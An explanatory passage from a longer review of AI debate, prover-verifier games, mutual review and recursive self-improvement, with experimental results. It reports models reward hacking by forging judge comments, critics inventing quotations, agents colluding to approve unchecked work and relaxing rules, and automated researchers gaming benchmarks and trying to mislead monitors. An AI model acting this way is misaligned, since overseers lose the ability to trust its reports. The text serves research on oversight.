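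Private codes, such as "punk" for "child", are the problem most clearly due to paired training, because they need a partner that learns to understand them. Lewis and colleagues could limit this drift by keeping one partner fixed. A single model can also drift from ordinary language when its reward ignores wording, but a fixed listener won't learn its new meanings.

Hidden weaknesses occur in all kinds of neural networks, including image classifiers and language models trained without self-play. Training two copies of a model together may make some weaknesses last longer, because copies that share a weakness won't expose it to each other. Likewise, when copies of one model agree on a wrong answer, they won't expose the error.

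Any system that becomes better than people at a task can produce unfamiliar strategies. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's moves look strange partly because it never learned the rules of thumb taught to human players. If so, the lack of human examples matters more than having a partner, and a single agent that learned from a reward alone could be just as hard to follow.

Subliminal learning can happen whenever a company trains a new model on the output of an older one, even if the two don't train each other. In mutual training, traits can pass in both directions. If both roles share one set of weights, as in Absolute Zero, filtering the messages between them can't stop a trait in one role from reaching the other.

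A badly written formal statement is a problem for any theorem prover, including a human one. A proposer makes this problem more urgent because it can produce new statements much faster than people can read them.

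## Can two agents be trained so that their work is easier to check?

People can often check one disputed line of a proof or program even when the whole is too long for them to check. In debate, two agents argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and each learns by self-play to persuade the judge. When researchers trained a language model this way on mathematics, it kept its accuracy, while a model trained only to convince the judge learned to fool the judge. But peak accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, and critics also learned to mislead judges. Two agents may also learn to approve each other's work without checking it. A method from 2026 almost eliminated this in a simple game by rewarding agents for insisting on evidence.

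### Narrowing a dispute to one number

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

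Suppose Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are up to 16. She says seven, but the right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the counts must add up to seven. Bob then chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half.

| Range | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
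| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so it isn't prime, and Bob wins. If a total is wrong, the total for at least one of its two halves must also be wrong, so Alice can choose which half contains her error but can't remove it. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Four splits are enough to narrow 16 numbers down to one, and 30 are enough for a billion.

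Bob has the harder job because he needs to know which half is wrong. For 16 numbers he can count the primes, but for a very large range the example assumes he has enormous computing power.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity classes, which group problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for the judge to check, they can solve the problems in NP. If two agents take turns, Alice can win on question q when

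∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond with a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

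The theorem assumes that both agents always find their best statement, with no limit on computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Language models and people don't meet these conditions, and Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy.

The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The table gives the percentage of pictures the judge identified correctly.

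| Pixels | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Commitment makes a large difference because a liar that has claimed an 8 can't switch to a 9 when a new pixel rules out the 8. The last column is also a demanding test because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about a picture.

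The debaters in this experiment searched ahead with full access to the judge rather than learning from training, so the result shows what strong play can achieve but not whether training would produce such play. They also couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas a language model can invent a quotation or a calculation.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half to dispute. A dishonest agent can remove that advantage by splitting an argument so that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It also arose in earlier experiments, though nobody had designed them to produce it.

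Their example is a number x that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both agents know from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't give the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Three of these claims are true and one is false.

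Bob can only guess which claim to dispute, so he has a one in four chance of picking the false one. Alice then divides the range covered by the claim he picked into four, and he has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that he is still following the false claim is 1 in 1,024. The debate therefore almost always ends on a true statement, and Alice wins with a false answer, even if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

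One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form that people can check. This protects Bob but gives up the main benefit of debate, which is that the agents have to work through only a small part of the argument in detail.

### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what Bob has to do. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and splits the argument into claims. Bob is the estimator and says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks his probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. In the final round, her reward is

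a(t − p).

Here p is Bob's probability and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The value of a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted the estimate.

In the example with four ranges, Bob can give each claim a probability of 0.75 and add that exactly one of them is false, which implies that Alice's conclusion is wrong. If she picks a claim at random and says "too low", she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, for an average of zero. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument, because Alice now has to find a flaw in his probabilities, which she can't do without knowing more than he does.

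Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can keep the prover's average reward low. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps may need every step to be right. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, such a proof could be certain to contain an error, just as Alice's four claims were. The protocol can't distinguish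 a correct argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

The guarantees also weaken quickly. In a debate with d levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, while a single final round can be worth up to 1. A signal that small could easily be lost in the noise of real training. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims at each split. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and more than a billion for ten. An early version of the work had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

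The first attempt to train language models in this game failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on reading questions. The smallest model's estimator stayed at about 60% accuracy, and its prover's reward was mostly negative. The provers often split a question into claims that had little to do with it.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives are hard to learn by ordinary training, though they don't consider the theory refuted. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their experiments can't rule out that explanation. They updated the prover once every five iterations and ran the smallest model for up to 100 iterations, so that prover was updated only about 20 times.

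### What happens when a model trains in debate

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser gives an answer and the judge hears no opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered questions about a story it could see only through quotations the debaters chose. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, and no other method in the study had this effect to a significant degree. But a debater could help in this setting just by showing the judge more of the story.

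Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a harder case, where the judge is given the whole problem but is less capable than the model it judges. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts provide the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights fixed, as the judge.

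In the single-adviser version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if Alice got six of the votes, she earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Neither version used the correct answers in training, but a third version did, to show how much was possible.

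| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak when she trained with a critic, whereas without one it fell while her reward kept rising. A team without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so it needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

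Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 66%, but its MCC is 0 because it is just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

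Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared about 90% of the time, and by 60% they appeared almost always. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed.

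Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when Alice lost, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. In early trials with no length limit, he wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

The evidence comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, so each update changed the model less. Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from this slower learning, although it doesn't easily explain the higher peak.

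### When the critic fools the judge

A similar experiment showed that the answers can improve while the judge gets worse. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

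The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other agent could no longer reply.

Solutions can keep improving under such a judge as long as it accepts correct ones more often than incorrect ones. If it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, it rejects most good work, but a correct solution is still five times as likely to be accepted. A company that only wants a better problem-solver might accept this, but not one that wants to rely on the judge's verdicts.

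These results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more effort into the debate instructions than into the consultancy instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their own results differ partly because the Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems. The word limit on their critic may matter just as much.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply to the critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations too, so the extra turn improved her accuracy without making the argument more honest.

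### When a critic is worth having

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined a judge's verdicts without training any of the models. A proposer wrote an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separate scores, each reflecting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two. A judge that accepted nine in ten answers regardless of whether they were correct would score 47 out of 100.

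| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 1.4 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gain in the first row was 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, which training would otherwise reinforce.

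Elasky and colleagues found that whether a pairing showed a clear gain depended on two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking itself after the critic had responded. The pattern is promising, but it is based on only five pairings and needs more tests.

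Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training on the result. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested a low-compute substitute for training, which is to generate several arguments and keep the most successful one. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

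All of these judges were language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that such models may be poor substitutes for people, so these experiments could underestimate how much debate would help a human judge. But people also have weaknesses, and training a debater against human judges would reward it for finding them.

### Updating both sides at once

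Irving and colleagues warned that two debaters trained together might learn to be honest and, because they no longer encountered lies, forget how to answer them. They might then lose to the next dishonest strategy.

Kenton and colleagues used the lower learning rate in their experiment because of this instability. To look for cycles, they tested each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling.

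Freezing one side would avoid the problem but remove much of the benefit. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn did no better than no critic. Another option is to keep old opponents. In an informal tic-tac-toe experiment, training against the strongest earlier version of the opponent was more stable than updating both players at once. With language models, keeping old opponents means storing many copies of a very large network.

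### Writing for a small verifier

A solution can be correct and still be very hard to follow. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this with a prover-verifier game on school mathematics problems. It has three roles:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- A sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince it.

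The verifier learns to catch the new kinds of mistake that the sneaky prover produces. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a small model can tell apart from convincing but wrong ones, for instance by showing the steps where a mistake could otherwise go unnoticed.

As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same training produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

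Elasky and colleagues point out that this kind of game is designed to produce readable reasoning more than true conclusions. The verifier also has to learn from problems with known answers, which is a serious limit in fields that have none.

Asking only for a clear layout doesn't have the same effect. Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic and told it to write its solutions as short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The steps were easier for the judge to read, but the model was still rewarded for convincing a judge it could fool.

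### Strengthening the evaluator

If an agent keeps finding weaknesses in its evaluator, the evaluator can also keep learning. An oversight league is modelled on AlphaStar's league, where StarCraft agents trained against many different opponents. The agent tries to get high marks, while the evaluator tries to catch undeserved ones. To stay ahead, the evaluator gets extra advantages, which might include seeing the agent's internal activity, comparing the agent with its earlier versions or using more computing time.

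The main objection is that people still have to check whether the evaluator's marks are right, and an evaluator that can follow a very capable agent may itself be too complex for them to check. Giving the evaluator extra information also doesn't ensure that it has the right goal. The league is useful only if the evaluator is easier to check than the agent, for example because it does a narrower job and people can test it on planted mistakes.

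Self-RedTeam uses the same kind of contest to make language models safer. One model alternates between an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, and a defender, which answers them. A reward model scores the exchange, and both roles learn continuously, so the defender also trains on new attacks. In tests with five Llama and Qwen models, the attacks became 17.8% more varied in meaning by one measure, and safety improved by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

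The method guarantees that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. A defender could stay safe by refusing every request, so under the guarantee for zero-sum games, its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well against any attack.

As in Go, nobody can confirm that training has reached an equilibrium. "Safe" means only that the reward model scores the reply as safe. If the reward model fails to detect some kind of harm, the defender can cause that harm at equilibrium, and the attacker gains nothing by exposing it. A defender that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee, so training also has to reward useful answers.

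### Why agents approve work they haven't checked

Opposed interests give one agent a reason to expose the other's mistakes. When two agents review each other's work and share the reward, they may both do better by approving everything. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a ten-episode game. In each episode, the agents do separate tasks, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. They are supposed to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the agents can send only about 1,000, so they should always reject.

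Each verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth about the other agent's work. If that work is right with probability p, the average rewards are

accept: 10p
reject: 10(1 − p).

Accepting scores higher on average whenever p is greater than one half. In this game the agents get about 87% of their tasks right, so accepting scores 8.7 points on average and rejecting scores 1.3. An agent that follows the rule finds out after most episodes that its verdict was scored as wrong. It keeps private notes between episodes, and after a few such results it often writes that the rule needn't apply so strictly. Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the logs, which can happen without the agents making a deal or intending to deceive anyone.

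An obvious remedy is a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and accepting bad work costs a further λ points. Accepting without evidence still pays more unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

This is about 11 for p = 0.87, 36 for p = 0.95 and 196 for p = 0.99. The more reliable the agents are, the larger the penalty has to be, so a team would have to keep raising it as the agents improve.

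PROVE bases the training reward on evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for every value of p. A correct verdict with the log earns a higher reward than a rejection without it, so the agents have a reason to obtain the log. A simple program checks whether the log arrived in full. Each message, private note and verdict also gets its own reward, based on the verdicts it affects. For example, the reward for a note depends on the agent's verdict in the next episode.

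Luo and colleagues trained a 27B Qwen model on games of six episodes and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, and the agents solved their own tasks about as well as before. In games where the log could be sent, acceptances backed by a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of all verdicts, so the agents had not simply learned to reject everything.

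After training, the agents still saw the same discouraging results after they rejected good work, but they wrote notes relaxing the rule less than half as often as before. When they did write one, the next verdict followed it 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

The remedy requires evidence that a program can recognise. It works here because the log is a fixed text and the researchers know which tasks were done correctly. In a review of a research plan, it may be unclear what would count as complete evidence. Honest agents that follow every rule can also cause problems that no such check would detect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they may still reveal unwanted information through their messages to each other.

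## Could such a loop outrun its supervisors, and what limits it?

A training loop could get ahead of the people supervising it in two ways. It could accelerate, so that each round brings a larger gain than the last, or it could improve slowly and still produce more work than people can inspect. Published runs of mutual training show little sign of acceleration, because most of their improvement comes early. But even without acceleration, people who check 300 random answers from a run of 6.3 million can miss tens of thousands of faulty ones, and more if they don't know what a fault looks like.

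### A simple model of acceleration

Suppose the first round of training raises a score by g points, and each later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total gain is

g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

or simply ng if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, the total approaches g / (1 − r). With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.6, the loop gains 25 points in all, however long it runs.

| r | Gains in the first five rounds | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
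|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 74 | 1,867 | None |

A test marked out of 100 could not record the last row, so measuring acceleration requires an open-ended scale, such as Elo ratings in games. On a test with a maximum score, gains shrink near the top even if the agent is improving just as fast.

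The model also measures time in rounds rather than days. If r is 0.6, faster rounds bring the 25 points sooner but don't add to them. If r is 1, the first round takes eight days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 16 days, though in practice some resource would run out first.

### What published runs suggest

In R-Zero, which relies on majority votes, the 4B model gained 5.5 points in mathematics in the first round, 0.3 in the second and 0.7 in the third, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The first round produced most of the improvement. No single value of r fits these changes. The third gain is more than twice the second, but both are small enough to be noise.

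In Self-Guided Self-Play, the theorem-proving method, the fitted curve levels off at 67.1% of the target theorems. That suggests r was below 1 late in training, but the formula used for the fit always levels off, and no solver could prove more than 100% of a fixed set.

The 27B model that learned from its own research gained 0.22 on MLR-Bench in the first cycle and 0.60 in the second, which would make r about 2.7. But the improvement came from finishing more papers, so it must stop once the model finishes all of them. On ScienceAgentBench, which a program scores, the gains were 1.6 and 1.3 points, so r was about 0.8. Two cycles give only one estimate of r per benchmark, and these two estimates disagree.

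A low r may also reflect a fault in the loop that researchers can fix. R-Diverse, which penalised repeated methods, still had a gain of 10 points after five rounds, while R-Zero had lost nearly all of its gain by then. These results also come from small models and fairly short runs. Companies have published little about how gains grow with the amount of reinforcement learning in their largest runs.

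### Computing, fresh tasks and verification

Harder tasks need more computing for each useful example. If the proposer moves from tasks that the solver gets right once in 100 attempts to tasks it gets right once in 10,000, each success takes about 100 times as many attempts on average, so the same amount of computing produces far fewer successes.

The proposer may also run out of suitable tasks. Late in one strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the solver's training. More computing power would allow more proposals, but they might be much like the earlier ones.

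Verification can improve much more slowly than the agents. Lean can check more proofs on more computers, but majority voting became less accurate as R-Zero's questions got harder, and a person can read only so many pages a day. If people have to approve every task, their working hours limit how fast the loop can run, whatever r would have been without them.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

The dispute over acceleration is mostly about AI research as a whole, in which companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this larger loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing for training. Automating all the research wouldn't be enough to cause this, because progress would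 still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the automated researchers improved.

Their calculation links three quantities:

- **Algorithmic efficiency.** If efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.
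- **Research effort.** This combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing used for experiments. The unknown is how much one extra ECI point adds to it.
- **The return to research.** Both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort goes with about a 1% rise in efficiency.

Suppose each ECI point makes research 15% more productive. A 1% rise in efficiency then adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%. That leads to another 1% rise in efficiency, so the loop only just sustains itself. If each point adds more than 15%, progress accelerates.

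Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a 1% rise in efficiency returns only about 0.6%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

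This 0.6 isn't the r of the simple model. Below the threshold, the growth rate in Cunningham and colleagues' model falls, but total progress has no upper limit. For example, if each round's gain is 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total eventually passes any given number, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points.

There is evidence on the other side. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues collect, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In November, OpenAI's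 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the capabilities of frontier models as "rapidly accelerating".

Rapid progress alone doesn't settle the question, because companies are also adding computing power, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Clark's forecast concerns automation, which could arrive without self-sustaining acceleration. More importantly, the 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight ECI points, the figure for those points would be 19%, above the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, even this calculation gives only 9%.

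Their other inputs are uncertain too. Their estimate of the return to research relies on 2024 data, and they link efficiency to ability by assuming that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If better algorithms work best with very large amounts of computing, the loop will slow down whenever growth in computing does. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration isn't self-sustaining now but could become so soon.

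AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total computing falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that stage needed no computing at all, the total would still be 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Proposer-solver pairs learn best on the same kinds of task, so they could speed up programming research a great deal while adding little in fields without a reliable checker.

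### An audit of 6.3 million answers

Even a loop with r well below 1 can produce too much to read. Suppose a run generates 6.3 million answers, which is realistic because the theorem-proving run without a guide had passed four million before its problems began to deteriorate. At five minutes per answer, one person would need 525,000 hours, or more than 260 working years, to read them all.

A random audit takes much less time. Reviewers can check 300 answers in 25 hours. If 1% of all the answers are faulty, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers find no faults, they can rule out a fault rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. But there could still be up to 63,000 faulty answers among the 6.3 million. To lower that bound to 63, they would need to check about 300,000 answers without finding a fault, which would take 25,000 hours.

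The audit also provides little information about any single stage of training. If the 300 answers come evenly from 20 stages, each stage contributes 15. Finding no faults in those 15 rules out only a fault rate above about 18% for that stage, so the audit could miss a sudden decline near the end. A team that worries most about the latest agents should take more of its sample from the latest rounds.

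All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise one with probability d, and a share f of the answers is faulty, the chance of finding nothing in n answers is

(1 − df)ⁿ.

Finding no faults in 300 answers only shows that df, the detection rate times the fault rate, is probably below 1%. If reviewers spot half the faults, the true fault rate could be as high as 2%, or 126,000 answers. If they spot one in ten, it could be 10%, or 630,000. If they can't recognise the fault at all, d is zero and the audit will find nothing at any fault rate, even if they read every answer.

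Adding reviewers helps only if they notice different faults. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that research by AI agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. People would then be confident in a wrong result. A team can estimate d by planting known faults among the answers, but this measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

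### Reviewers who fell behind

Software companies already face a milder version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

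By then, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company's total output had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

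For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and so did the share they accepted. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and these measures don't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The study shows that human attention became scarcer, but not how much harm this caused.

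The company is also an easier case than a self-play loop. Its developers usually knew what each change was for, and customers could complain if the product broke. In mutual training, a proposer may also invent the task, and nobody outside the loop needs the answer.

### One model that improves another

The nearest real case of AI improving AI comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, look for ways to correct bad behaviour in other models.

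People set the goals by choosing ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, and selecting public benchmarks for each. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from models. The models to be corrected were small open ones, with 2 to 7 billion weights.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results, so one could build on another's method.

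For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Depending on the benchmark, fixed rules or a language model graded the answers.

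For all ten failures, the leading method improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

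This comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test it and try again. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, calls their methods "one-shot". The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The tests on hidden benchmarks are better evidence that the improvements were real.

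The methods that brought improvements may also have weakened instruction-following. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass the evaluator's check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but falls with all ten methods suggest a real decline.

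The methods also became more complex during a run, and later methods scored higher. But among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score was weak or even reversed. Complexity was a poor guide to what worked, as with the proposer's convoluted theorems.

### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs

Before an agent could train a model, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description. After training, a third monitor scanned the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning.

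Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plan. Some runs belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky repeat, and none became a reported result.

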